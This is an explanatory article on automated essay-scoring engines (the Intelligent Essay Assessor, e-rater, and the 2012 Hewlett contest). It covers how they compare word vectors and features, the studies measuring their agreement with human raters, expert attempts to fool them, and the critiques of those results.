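"The ventricle pumps blood to the atrium" reverses the anatomy but still scores 3.9, because the words are the same and still add up to (4.24, 0). "Blood the to ventricle pumps atrium the" also scores 3.9, since addition gives the same total in any order. "The atrium pumps blood to the atrium" gets the same score in this tiny space because the reduction has merged "atrium" and "ventricle".

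With a few hundred dimensions, related words end up near each other, whether their meanings are similar or opposite. In a sample from a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, Landauer and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.18 for both synonym pairs and antonym pairs, more than 12 times the average for unrelated words.

A less obvious weakness of the averaging is that an essay that resembles nothing in the sample can still get a respectable score for quality, because the weights matter only relative to each other. For example, an essay with cosines of only 0.10 and 0.05 to essays scored 5 and 2 would get a 4. The developers therefore flagged an essay for a human reader if its nearest neighbours were unusually far away or if their scores varied too much. They acknowledged that such an essay might be off the subject or "superbly creative and unique".

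The engine also uses the length of an essay's vector to measure how much relevant content the essay contains. Vector length differs from word count because, according to Landauer and colleagues, an essay that just repeated "the heart" hundreds of times would have a short vector. Regression combines the two content measures with measures of style and mechanics. In the developers' tests, content accounted for 70% to 80% of the prediction.

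### Agreement with raters

The developers knew that word order matters. In *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order*, Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) gave two sentences that the method treats as identical, one about an office worker with a drinking problem and the other about a drunken manager who hits a sales worker with a bottle. They asked how often word order matters in practice.

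Ninety-four undergraduates wrote about 250 words each on the heart and took a short-answer test on the same subject. Two professional readers at ETS scored the essays from 1 to 5 for knowledge. The engine, trained on 27 encyclopedia articles, produced scores that correlated with the readers' average at 0.77, the same as the correlation between the two readers. The engine's scores correlated with the short-answer test at 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the readers' average.

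The short-answer result is better evidence of validity than agreement with the readers alone, because the short-answer test measured the same knowledge without using the essays. The number of words in an essay had almost no correlation with the readers' scores (0.03), while vector length correlated with them at 0.65, so the engine was not just rewarding long essays.

The same study covered 273 psychology essays. The engine's scores correlated with the readers' average score at 0.64, and the readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.65. On one of the three topics, attachment in children, the readers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.19, yet the engine's scores correlated with their average at 0.61. If the readers' errors were independent, even a perfect engine would be expected to reach only about 0.57. The topic had just 55 essays, so some of the engine's agreement with the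 readers was probably luck.

Landauer and colleagues later pooled results from 3,296 essays, including answers from the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, and stories by schoolchildren.

| Essays | Number | Correlation between two readers | Correlation of engine with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised tests | 2,263 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Classroom tests | 1,033 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| of which: the Great Depression | 237 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
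| of which: Sigmund Freud | 239 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| of which: Carl Rogers | 96 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The averages support the developers' claim that the engine agreed with readers about as well as readers agreed with each other. But some individual results were poor, particularly on Freud and Rogers, where the readers agreed closely with each other and the engine agreed with them much less.

It is also unclear how much of the success on standardised tests came from comparing meanings. On one GMAT task, the quality measure improved until the engine had about 100 scored essays to compare with. But once the developers added vector length, style and mechanics, six comparison essays worked as well as 400, both giving a correlation of 0.87. The other measures could evidently account for most of that correlation. The developers also report that vector length often correlated with word count, and that the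 standardised essays were more like Page's in this respect. So on some tasks the engine may have been closer to PEG than its design suggests.

Results were weaker outside ordinary exams. In *The Credible Grading Machine*, Streeter, Psotka and colleagues tested the engine on about 1,500 staff memos by US Army captains. Its correlation with the instructors' grades averaged 0.50. Retired instructors regraded some of the memos, and the best regrader on each assignment also averaged 0.50. One retired instructor's correlation was close to zero, and none of these grades were very reliable.

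The developers argued that the method works because it is hard to write a long, correct account of something in words that could equally well express a very different meaning. That is plausible for students who are trying to show what they know. Landauer and colleagues also ordered the heart essays by quality without using any human scores, by finding the main way the essays differed, and this ordering correlated with the readers' scores at 0.62. They justified the procedure on the grounds that "students will try to do what they are asked". Both the procedure and the interpretation of the correlations depend on that assumption.

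### Reversed facts and garbled sentences

In 2001 the company said on its website that the engine understood the meaning of essays and measured factual knowledge. Tim McGee, who ran a college writing programme, tested this claim by altering the sample essays in the site's public demonstration, as he describes in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*.

He first put the sentences of an essay on the heart in reverse order, and the score didn't change. Then he took a history essay on the Great Depression that had received the top score of 5 and reversed as many facts as he could. He changed "biggest" to "smallest", "was" to "was not", and Roosevelt from a moderate to a radical. The essay still got a 5, as one would expect, since antonyms tend to lie about as close together as synonyms.

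Finally, McGee garbled an essay on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, until it included a proposal to "fasten his angular gyrus to his occipital lobe". On a 10-point scale, the content score fell from 7 to 6, the mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7. He had changed some of the words as well as their order, which is probably why the content score changed at all. When he resubmitted the three altered essays four years later, they got the same scores.

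Three essays are too few to show how often the engine went wrong, but they are enough to refute the claim that it measured factual accuracy. The result for the garbled essay is more surprising, because the developers' chapter describes a check that compares the order of words in an essay with typical sequences in printed text. McGee doesn't mention any warning from the engine about that essay.

The chapter also says the engine checked for unusual patterns of repetition, since a writer could modestly raise the content measures by repeating rare words from the subject. It also compared every pair of essays to find copying. In one case, a student had replaced most of the content words in another student's essay with synonyms. The professor had read the two essays minutes apart without noticing, but the engine flagged them. Its insensitivity to wording and order is a weakness in scoring but helps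 it catch plagiarism.

### The Pearson Test of English

Pearson later used the engine in the Pearson Test of English Academic, which it launched in 2009 for people who want to study in English. Test-takers write essays of 200 to 300 words and summaries of 50 to 70 words, and the engine scores both. (Latent semantic analysis has also been a common way to score students' summaries in research.)

Pearson (2019) reports training the engine on more than 50,000 written responses from field tests. Two raters scored each response for content, grammar, vocabulary, spelling, structure and other traits, and a third rater also scored it when they disagreed. Pearson drew the raters from a pool of more than 200 in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The engine needs 200 to 500 scored responses for each writing task, according to de Jong, Foltz and Zheng (2012).

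Scores from pairs of human raters correlated at 0.87, and the engine's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.88. Both figures are for a test-taker's total score across all traits and written answers. Adding up many scores evens out errors, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the engine scores the content of a single essay. Pearson also says the engine has detectors for off-topic responses, which may go to a human reader.

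### Detecting an essay on the wrong topic

Without a check on relevance, a student could memorise one good essay and submit it for any task. Comparing the essay with others already scored on the same task can expose this, but ETS could not rely on that method in Criterion, its online writing service, because teachers could make up new tasks that had no scored essays.

Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, compared essays with the wording of the task using cosines between weighted word counts. They had also tried reducing the dimensions, but found that this worked worse, possibly because it blurs the difference between the task's exact words and related ones, and the exact words are a strong clue that an essay is on topic.

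A fixed cut-off for similarity did not work, because tasks differ in how much vocabulary they share with the essays written for them, and words such as "agree" and "opinion" appear in essays on almost anything. So the program ranks a set of tasks, including the essay's own, by their similarity to the essay. The essay passes if its own task ranks near the top.

The researchers tested this on 8,000 essays that students in grades 6 to 12 wrote for 36 tasks, and compared it with two methods that need training essays for each task. One used cut-offs for similarity to the task and to the scored essays. The other gave more weight to words that are common in essays on the task but rare in essays on other tasks.

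| Method | Needs training essays on the task | On-topic essays wrongly flagged | Wrong-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-offs | Yes | 5.0% | 38.0% |
| Task-specific words | Yes | 4.7% | 28.2% |
| Ranking against other tasks | No | 6.8% | 22.9% |

For the ranking method, these figures apply when a task ranked in the top ten of about 35 counts as a match. This standard is generous, but the researchers thought wrongly accusing a student was worse than missing an off-topic essay.

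An essay that only copies the task's text defeats the ranking method completely, because its cosine with that task is 1 and the right task ranks first. Students do submit such essays, along with what Higgins and colleagues call "irrelevant musings". One test-taker wrote a letter to the computer, saying that she did not need this part of the test and hoped it would not be offended by her laziness.

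To catch both kinds, the researchers built a separate filter with five features:

- similarity to the task
- the number of words, leaving out very common ones
- the proportion of the essay's words that do not occur in the task
- the variety of its vocabulary
- signs that the writer is addressing someone, such as "hello", "thanks" or the name of the test

Copied essays are too similar to the task and musings are not similar enough, so the filter used a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can learn to flag both extremes. At the settings the researchers considered reasonable, it missed 12.7% of bad-faith essays from the GMAT, 30.0% from the GRE and 36.8% from TOEFL. It wrongly flagged about 1% of normal essays in the GMAT and GRE comparisons and 5.9% in the TOEFL comparison.

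These results may overstate the classifier's accuracy. The bad-faith essays came from university-level tests, but the normal ones came from schoolchildren, so the classifier could have learned differences between the two groups that had nothing to do with bad faith. For example, a school essay is unlikely to contain the word "GMAT".

### Relevance as a matter of degree

An essay can also be partly on topic, so some engines score adherence to the task as a trait. They typically fit a separate linear regression for each writing task, using essays whose adherence raters have scored. The trait score gives students more useful information than an off-topic flag, but this approach again requires many scored essays for every task.

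Copying is a problem here too. The equation is likely to treat overlap with the task's wording as a sign of relevance, so a writer can raise the score by working the task's phrases into an otherwise empty essay. Adding copied essays to the training set would help only partly, because a single linear weight cannot raise the score for moderate overlap and lower it for extreme overlap. The equation would need something like the ETS filter's count of words that do not come from the task, and a writer could raise that count by adding any other words.

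## e-rater: scoring grammar and organisation, and the 2001 test by expert writers

E-rater, the scoring engine ETS has used since 1999, produces the scores in Criterion, ETS's writing service. Like the Intelligent Essay Assessor, it compares an essay's vocabulary with that of essays already scored. But most of its score comes from errors, organisation and the length of the essay's parts, which makes it more similar to PEG.

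*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version of e-rater, which replaced a pool of about 60 features with ten. This version is easier to understand because the same ten features apply to every writing task. The experts who tried to fool e-rater in 2001 were testing the first version.

### The ten features

| Feature | What e-rater computes |
|---|---|
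| Grammar | Rate of errors such as wrong agreement or badly formed verbs |
| Usage | Rate of wrongly used words |
| Mechanics | Rate of typing errors and missing punctuation |
| Style | Rate of faults such as overused words |
| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph layout |
| Development | Average length of the essay's parts |
| Vocabulary | How common or rare the words are, from an index of word frequencies |
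| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Closest score level | The score level whose essays have the most similar vocabulary |
| Similarity to top essays | The cosine between the essay's vocabulary and that of the best essays |

The program adjusts the four error rates because many essays have no errors of a given kind. It adds 1 to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. As Attali and Burstein point out, a short essay without errors then has a higher adjusted rate than a long one. Before the logarithm, the rate for an error-free essay is 0.005 at 200 words and 0.0025 at 400. So features meant to measure correctness also depend slightly on the essay's length.

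For the two vocabulary comparisons in the last rows of the table, each word gets a weight:

weight = (F / MaxF) × log(N / Nᵢ)

F is how often the word occurs in the essay, and MaxF is the same count for the essay's most frequent word. N is the number of training essays, and Nᵢ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every training essay gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0. The program weights the words in the combined training essays at each of the six score levels in the same way, then computes the cosine between the essay and each level. Unlike latent semantic analysis, this method doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, so it treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated.

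### Measuring grammaticality

To find grammatical errors, e-rater counts pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech in a large collection of edited text. It then searches student essays for pairs that are much rarer in that text than their individual frequencies would predict.

Suppose the collection has a million words. The word "a" occurs 20,000 times, and 5% of all words are plural nouns. If words came in random order, "a" would stand before a plural noun about 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 times. The actual count is 10. A common way to express the gap is

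log₂(actual count / expected count) = log₂(10 / 1,000) ≈ −6.6

where 0 means that the pair is exactly as frequent as chance would make it. With a cut-off of, say, −5, the program flags "a desks" as an error, even if nobody ever wrote a rule about "a" and plurals.

Parts of speech matter here because most pairs of specific words are too rare to judge. If "purple" occurs 20 times in the collection and "tariff" 30 times, the expected count for "purple tariff" is 0.0006, so the pair would almost certainly be absent even if it were grammatical.

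The ten exceptions in the example could be phrases like "a sports car" and "a savings account". These are correct, but the program would flag them in a student's essay unless its builders had added an exception. It might also flag other phrasing that is unusual but correct.

Errors that depend on words further apart can go undetected. In "The results of the experiment was surprising", the verb should be "were", but every pair of adjacent words is ordinary, including "experiment was". Even "results was" can be correct, as in "The cause of these results was a faulty sensor." A false or absurd sentence can also easily pass. Nicolas Wright's warning about rabid aardvarks, which PEG scored highly, was grammatical.

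Some errors are better suited to a classifier, a program trained to make one particular decision. For example, a classifier can estimate from the surrounding words whether "their" or "there" is more likely, and flag the essay if the writer used the other. The detector for overused words takes seven measurements of each word, including its share of the whole essay and of each paragraph, and was trained on essays in which human judges had marked the repetition. It could still wrongly flag "uniform" in an essay about school uniforms, where the word is hard to avoid.

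Every detector of this kind has a threshold, and setting it to flag less correct writing means missing more errors. Criterion's style feedback also covers things that aren't errors, such as passive sentences.

### Organisation, development and length

To compute its two most heavily weighted features, e-rater divides the essay into parts and labels each one as introductory material, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The labelling program was trained on a large set of hand-labelled essays.

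The organisation feature compares these labels with a minimum layout of eight parts: an introduction, three main points, a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point would not raise the organisation score. Attali and Burstein print a labelled essay by a student who grew up in Korea, on whether people should do what they want or what they ought to. It has an introduction with a thesis, two main points, one supporting idea and a conclusion. By a simple count, it lacks a third main point and two supporting ideas.

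The development feature is the average length of the parts. Attali and Burstein took care to keep their features fairly independent of essay length, but these two together come close to measuring it, since

number of words = number of parts × average words per part

An essay with all eight parts at an average of 40 words has 320 words. Adding 80 words of filler to those parts raises the average to 50 words, which also raises the development score. To score well on both features, a student has to write a fairly long essay, but not necessarily a good one, because neither feature checks whether a "supporting idea" supports anything. A writer who spends the whole essay on one carefully built argument may lose points for the two missing main points.

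### From ten numbers to one score

Like PEG, e-rater multiplies standardised features by their weights and adds the results. It then rescales the sums so that their mean and standard deviation match those of a single rater.

When Attali and Burstein fitted the weights to raters' scores, organisation averaged a little over a quarter of the total weight and development somewhat less than a fifth. The other eight features each averaged less than 10%. The two vocabulary comparisons together accounted for 15%.

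The example below uses invented weights close to those averages. The values run so that a positive number is always better.

| Features | Combined weight | This essay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.28 | +1.0 | +0.28 |
| Development | 0.17 | +1.0 | +0.17 |
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 0.27 | −1.0 | −0.27 |
| Vocabulary and word length | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| The two vocabulary comparisons | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

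The sum is 0.18. If the sums for all essays have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, this essay is 0.3 standard deviations above average. The raters' scores in the 2006 study had a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 1.31, so the essay's score is 3.67 + 0.3 × 1.31, or about 4.1, which rounds to 4. The essay is one standard deviation worse than average on all four kinds of error, but it still scores above average because it has the expected parts and they are long.

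Regression produces scores that are less spread out than the raters' scores. Attali and Burstein note that a narrow spread generally improves agreement, as it did for the middle-only engine in the invented example earlier. They still rescaled the scores to widen the spread, because a machine that stands in for a second rater should use the scale as a rater does.

The second version of e-rater also lets an expert choose the weight of each feature. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, object that engines usually combine features by statistics alone, so both the features and their weights can change from one writing task to the next. GRE test developers used the expert option to set up scoring for one kind of task with only five sample essays.

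Setting weights by hand reduced agreement with raters surprisingly little. Scores based on one fixed set of average weights matched raters' scores about as well as scores based on weights fitted to each task. This is convenient for ETS, but it also means that ETS cannot use agreement with raters to determine which weights are right.

### Agreement on ordinary essays

The 2006 study covered more than 25,000 essays on 64 writing tasks, written by pupils in grades 6 to 12 and candidates for the GMAT and TOEFL. E-rater agreed with a human rater at least as well as two human raters agreed with each other, except on the GMAT task in which candidates critique an argument. On sixth-grade essays, unweighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats all disagreements equally, was below 0.30 between the two human raters and 0.30 to 0.33 between e-rater and a human rater.

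Attali and Burstein thought this kind of comparison was not enough. They wrote that an engine using only essay length could agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with one another, and that such a system "is not valid". Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, which argues against automated scoring, cites them on the point that agreement is not an adequate justification.

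As a stricter test they found nearly 2,000 students who had written two essays on different tasks. The e-rater scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, about the same as the average of two raters (0.58) and higher than a single rater (0.51). A student's e-rater score on one essay correlated at 0.53 with a rater's score on the other. Dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities estimates what this correlation would be if neither score contained random error:

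0.53 / √(0.59 × 0.51) ≈ 0.97

On these essays, e-rater and the human raters ranked students nearly the same way. But students who write at length on one task probably do so on another, and this test cannot separate that habit from writing skill.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's studies of e-rater. In one, a version that used the same weights for every task and left out the vocabulary comparisons, which were meant to measure content, correlated with a human rater at 0.79 on tasks that ask for an opinion on an issue and 0.76 on those that ask for a critique of an argument. Fitting each task separately and adding the vocabulary comparisons raised these correlations to only 0.80 and 0.79. The study concluded that raters had not given content much importance, but it is at least as likely that comparing word counts is a poor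 way to measure content. In the 2006 study, the two vocabulary features were also by far the least consistent between a student's two essays.

### The engine that the experts attacked

The first version of e-rater built a separate equation for each writing task. It could extract 50 to 60 features, and regression kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted the scores for that task, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*. The features fell into three groups:

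- sentence structure, such as subordinate clauses and the verbs "would", "could", "should", "might" and "may"
- organisation, judged largely by cue words such as "in conclusion" and "presumably"
- vocabulary related to the task

The program also split each essay into arguments and compared each argument's vocabulary with that of essays already scored. It relied on surface clues to decide where an argument began. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998) lists among these clues the words "this" and "these", which may show that the writer is still on the same topic, and infinitive clauses, which in some contexts open a new argument.

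*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) tested how much knowing about such features would help a writer. At least two of the five researchers, Jill Burstein and Martin Chodorow, had worked on e-rater.

### The 2001 test

The researchers invited writing experts to trick e-rater. Twenty-seven people wrote essays, including students, linguistics professors, ETS writing assessment specialists and the coordinator of a university language centre. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it searched for, along with information about the GRE writing test.

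There were four GRE tasks, two of each kind. Each participant got two of them and was asked to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why e-rater should get the scores wrong. The participants wrote 63 essays in total.

Two trained raters scored every essay on the usual GRE scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for off-topic essays. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any writer intended. The researchers treated the average of the two scores as the score the essay deserved and compared e-rater's score with it. Wendler and Bridgeman report the results.

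| Outcome | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 30 | 24 |
| Error in the intended direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| Error of at least one point in that direction | 20 | 6 |
| Error of at least two points in that direction | 8 | 3 |

The other nine essays came without a prediction.

Errors of half a point matter little, because an engine that gives only whole scores must miss the raters' average by at least that much when, for example, they give a 3 and a 4. Even without those cases, two-thirds of the attempts to get too high a score gained at least one point, and three gained at least three points on a six-point scale. Getting too low a score was much harder, and the writers' predictions of low scores were no better than chance.

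The most successful trick was to write a few paragraphs and repeat them. A more careful version repeated a paragraph with a slightly reworded first sentence, a few changed key words and the remaining sentences in a different order. Other essays rambled, reasoned badly or missed the point, but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

*Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), reports that a few essays in the study got the top score of 6 from e-rater but very low scores from the human raters. Some of these essays repeated whole paragraphs. Others reused key phrases from a task that called for analysis and simply agreed with it. The essays that e-rater scored too low included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. The low scores for essays with subtle transitions fit a program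 that looked for cue words, because such transitions don't use them.

Agreement between e-rater and the raters fell sharply compared with the ordinary GRE essays in the 2000 study.

| Scores within one point of each other | Two raters | e-rater and a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essays, 2000 | 99% | 93% |
| Essays written to fool e-rater, 2001 | 92% | 65% |

Although the trick essays were odd, the human raters still largely agreed on their quality, with scores that correlated at 0.82. E-rater's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.42 and 0.37.

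These numbers do not measure how often real candidates would succeed, because the participants were mostly experts and the researchers gave them a description of the engine. But candidates could download detailed reports on e-rater from the ETS website, and they could think of pasting a paragraph several times without reading any of them.

The researchers concluded that e-rater might score inaccurately if it were the only scoring method in a high-stakes test. According to NCTE, they also thought ETS could do more to train raters in the aspects of writing that e-rater doesn't measure.

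### Flags for repeated paragraphs and other oddities

The second version's features would not have stopped the repetition trick by themselves. Suppose a student writes an introduction, one main point with support and a conclusion, then pastes in the main point and its support twice more. If the labelling program treats each copy as a new point, the essay has all eight parts. Its error rates barely change, or improve a little because of the added 1. The overused-word detector might flag the repetition, but style has a small weight. The cap at three main points limits what further copies can gain.

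In response to the 2001 study, ETS added advisories to later versions of e-rater that flagged essays with this kind of repetition and sent them to human raters without an e-rater score. Other advisories flag essays that share little vocabulary with the task, are unusually long or short, or contain too many errors.

Before e-rater joined GRE scoring in 2008, ETS tested the flags on essays from more than 750,000 responses written in 2006 and 2007. The flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that raters had scored 0, while sending only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays for an extra human reading.

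One flag marked essays of more than 800 words as too long. Most of the essays it marked had between 800 and 1,000 words, and raters had given the top score to 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays in that range. ETS therefore raised the limit to 1,000 words.

Such flags catch only the tricks that someone has anticipated. Perelman later got high e-rater scores for essays by BABEL, a program that writes fluent nonsense and repeats itself less crudely.

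### Pairing the engine with a rater

A human reader is the more general safeguard, and ETS has combined e-rater with human raters in two ways. On the GMAT, e-rater replaced one of the usual two raters, so its score counted. ETS could have done the same on the GRE, and had good reason to if accuracy were the only consideration.

Wendler and Bridgeman report a study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. ETS used different combinations of scores from one sitting to predict the human score on the other.

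| Scoring of each essay | Predictions within half a point | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| Two raters | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One rater, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| One rater combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Combining a human rater with e-rater did slightly better than using two human raters. ETS nevertheless chose to use e-rater only as a check, mainly because its errors affected some groups of test-takers more than others.

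Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, describe how e-rater is used to check a human rater's score. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the rater's, the rater's score stands. If the gap is larger, a second rater reads the essay and the two human scores are averaged, with a further reading if the human scores differ by more than a point. The reported score therefore never includes e-rater's score.

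If the flags miss an essay of repeated paragraphs, a human rater might give it a 2 and e-rater a 5.6. Averaging the scores would give 3.8. Under the check rule, a second rater would read the essay and probably also give it a 2, making the reported score 2.

The rule reduces the saving, because ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second rater anyway. The check works only when the engine's score differs from the rater's, so if both score an essay too highly because it is long and tidy, the error isn't caught.

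### Groups that e-rater scored higher or lower

In ETS's test of e-rater on GRE essays, the overall average scores from e-rater and human raters differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on issue tasks and 0.02 on argument tasks. The differences were larger for some groups. E-rater scored test-takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did on issue tasks, and African American test-takers as much as 0.18 lower on argument tasks.

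A later study, again in Wendler and Bridgeman, found a similar pattern in issue essays from 2009 and 2010.

| Group | Essays | Rater's average | e-rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Tested in Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
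| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 |

The gap between e-rater's scores and human raters' scores stands out for mainland China. Language cannot fully explain it, because the gap does not appear in Taiwan. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, studying the gap for ETS, suspected coaching schools in mainland China that have students memorise long stretches of general, grammatically correct text. Human raters mark such text down if it is off topic, but e-rater could not detect it. The gap was smaller on argument tasks, where memorised text is harder to fit in, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

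If they are right, many candidates were already doing something close to what the 2001 experts did, possibly without thinking of e-rater, since the same schools would have taught it for human raters too. ETS responded with software that looks for close similarities between candidates' essays. It also gave the GRE narrower writing tasks, such as examining the unstated assumptions of an argument, so that a memorised general answer would fit less well.

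The weights may also contribute. Attali and Burstein mention an earlier finding that TOEFL candidates from Asia scored higher than other candidates on organisation but lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. Organisation carries more than a quarter of the weight, which favours that pattern, and moving weight to the error features would favour the opposite one. When ETS had expert raters reread the essays with the largest disagreements, the results were consistent with this: e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content.

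The ETS studies contain no comparably specific explanation for the slightly lower e-rater scores of African American candidates. Averaging e-rater's score with a human rater's would have lowered these candidates' results a little and raised those of candidates in China, and the check rule prevents both effects.

The same weakness affects the scoring of AI-written essays even more. ETS reports that e-rater scores them too high because its weights were derived from human essays, in which strong language usually goes with strong writing overall. AI-written essays can have excellent language but weak reasoning and evidence, and human raters gave them lower scores than e-rater did.

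## The 2012 Hewlett contest: agreement with raters and the effect of length

The published results for PEG, the Intelligent Essay Assessor and e-rater came from different essays, so they cannot show which engine was most accurate. In 2012 the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), funded by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a US charity, ran nine commercial engines on the same essays. Most US states were then preparing new school tests. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2013 that the two groups of states developing them hoped machine scoring would save time and money. One group, Smarter Balanced, had originally planned to score all the writing by machine.

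ASAP had a private trial and a public contest. Nine testing companies, including ETS and Pearson, entered the trial. Mark Shermis, a dean of education who had worked under Ellis Page, analysed the results with the data scientist Ben Hamner. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* (2012) reports that in April 140 contestants received about 2,300 essays to score, and that the three whose scores agreed best with the raters' would share $100,000. Zeus News quotes Jaison Morgan, one of the organisers, as saying that the trial would show states what they could already buy and the contest would bring in new people and investment.

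### Results on eight sets of student writing

The organisers gathered 22,029 pieces of writing from tests in six states. They released 60% of each set with scores for training and split the rest into two test sets. The main critique of the trial is *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), which first appeared in 2013. Les Perelman had directed the writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His critique describes an important part of the method, which is how each set's final score came from the raters' scores.

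| Set | Writing task | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter to a newspaper on how computers affect people | Sum of two raters' scores |
| 2 | Argumentative essay, with one score for content and style (2a) and one for grammar and spelling (2b) | First rater's score |
| 3 | How the setting affects a cyclist in a text | Higher of two scores |
| 4 | Why a story ends with a certain paragraph | Higher of two scores |
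| 5 | Question on a reading passage | Higher of two scores |
| 6 | Obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building | Higher of two scores |
| 7 | Narrative | Sum of two raters' scores |
| 8 | Narrative | Sum of two raters' scores, with a third rater for some essays |

Shermis and Hamner presented the results of the trial in *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays: Analysis* (2012). The table gives the agreement between two raters and the median for the nine engines.

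| Set | Exact agreement, two raters | Exact agreement, median engine | QWK, two raters | QWK, median engine | QWK, range of engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2a | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2b | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
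| 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

Shermis's university announced that humans and software had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy". The median engine's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was higher than the two human raters' in five rows of the results table and lower in four. Its exact agreement was higher than theirs only on essay sets 5 and 6.

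Perelman points out that 28 of the engines' 81 QWK figures were below the usual minimum of 0.70, compared with one of the raters' nine. Nine of the 28 came from one engine, MetaMetrics' Lexile Writing Analyser, which measures the general complexity of a text and had no training on the contest's writing tasks.

### Did engines and raters face the same test?

Perelman's main objection is that the study compared the two raters with each other but the engines with the final score. The effect of this difference depends on how the final score was determined.

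On sets 3 to 6, the final score was the higher of the two raters' scores, which favoured the engines. Suppose an answer falls between a 2 and a 3, and each rater is independently equally likely to give either. The two raters will match half the time. But an engine that always gives such answers a 3 will match the final score 75% of the time, because the final score is a 2 only when both raters give a 2. Engines trained on final scores can learn to do this. On set 5, the raters' scores averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the final scores averaged 2.51, and the engines' averages ran from 2.44 to 2.54.

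Shermis disputed how much this mattered. The raters still outperformed the median engine on sets 3 and 4, so the objection mainly casts doubt on the engines' lead on sets 5 and 6.

Sets 1, 7 and 8 add two raters' scores together, so by Uto's argument the fair comparison is with one further rater. If two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, a third rater should correlate with their total at

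r / √((1 + r) / 2)

| Set | Correlation of two raters | Expected for one further rater | Median engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

So a typical engine did about as well as another human rater would have, but the engines' higher QWK on these sets does not mean they outperformed human raters.

Comparing exact agreement on the same sets is unfair to the engines. The rubric for set 1 stops at 6, but the study reports the raters' averages as about 8.6, so it must have doubled their scores to match the scale of the totals. A doubled score can take only six values, while the total can take eleven. If two raters give a 3 and a 4, for example, the total is 7, and an engine that predicts 8 has missed, even though 8 is the second rater's doubled score. Perelman cites the raters' large lead in exact agreement on set 1 without allowing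 for this.

Set 2 has the cleanest comparison because the first rater's score was final, and both the second rater and the engines were judged against it. The second rater reached a QWK of 0.80 for content and style and 0.76 for grammar and spelling, while the best engine reached 0.74 and 0.69.

Perelman concluded that the data gave some, but not conclusive, support to the view that human raters were more reliable than machines, especially on longer pieces scored for writing ability. Set 2 fits that conclusion, but Sets 1 and 8, which also contain longer pieces, do not when the comparison is with one additional rater.

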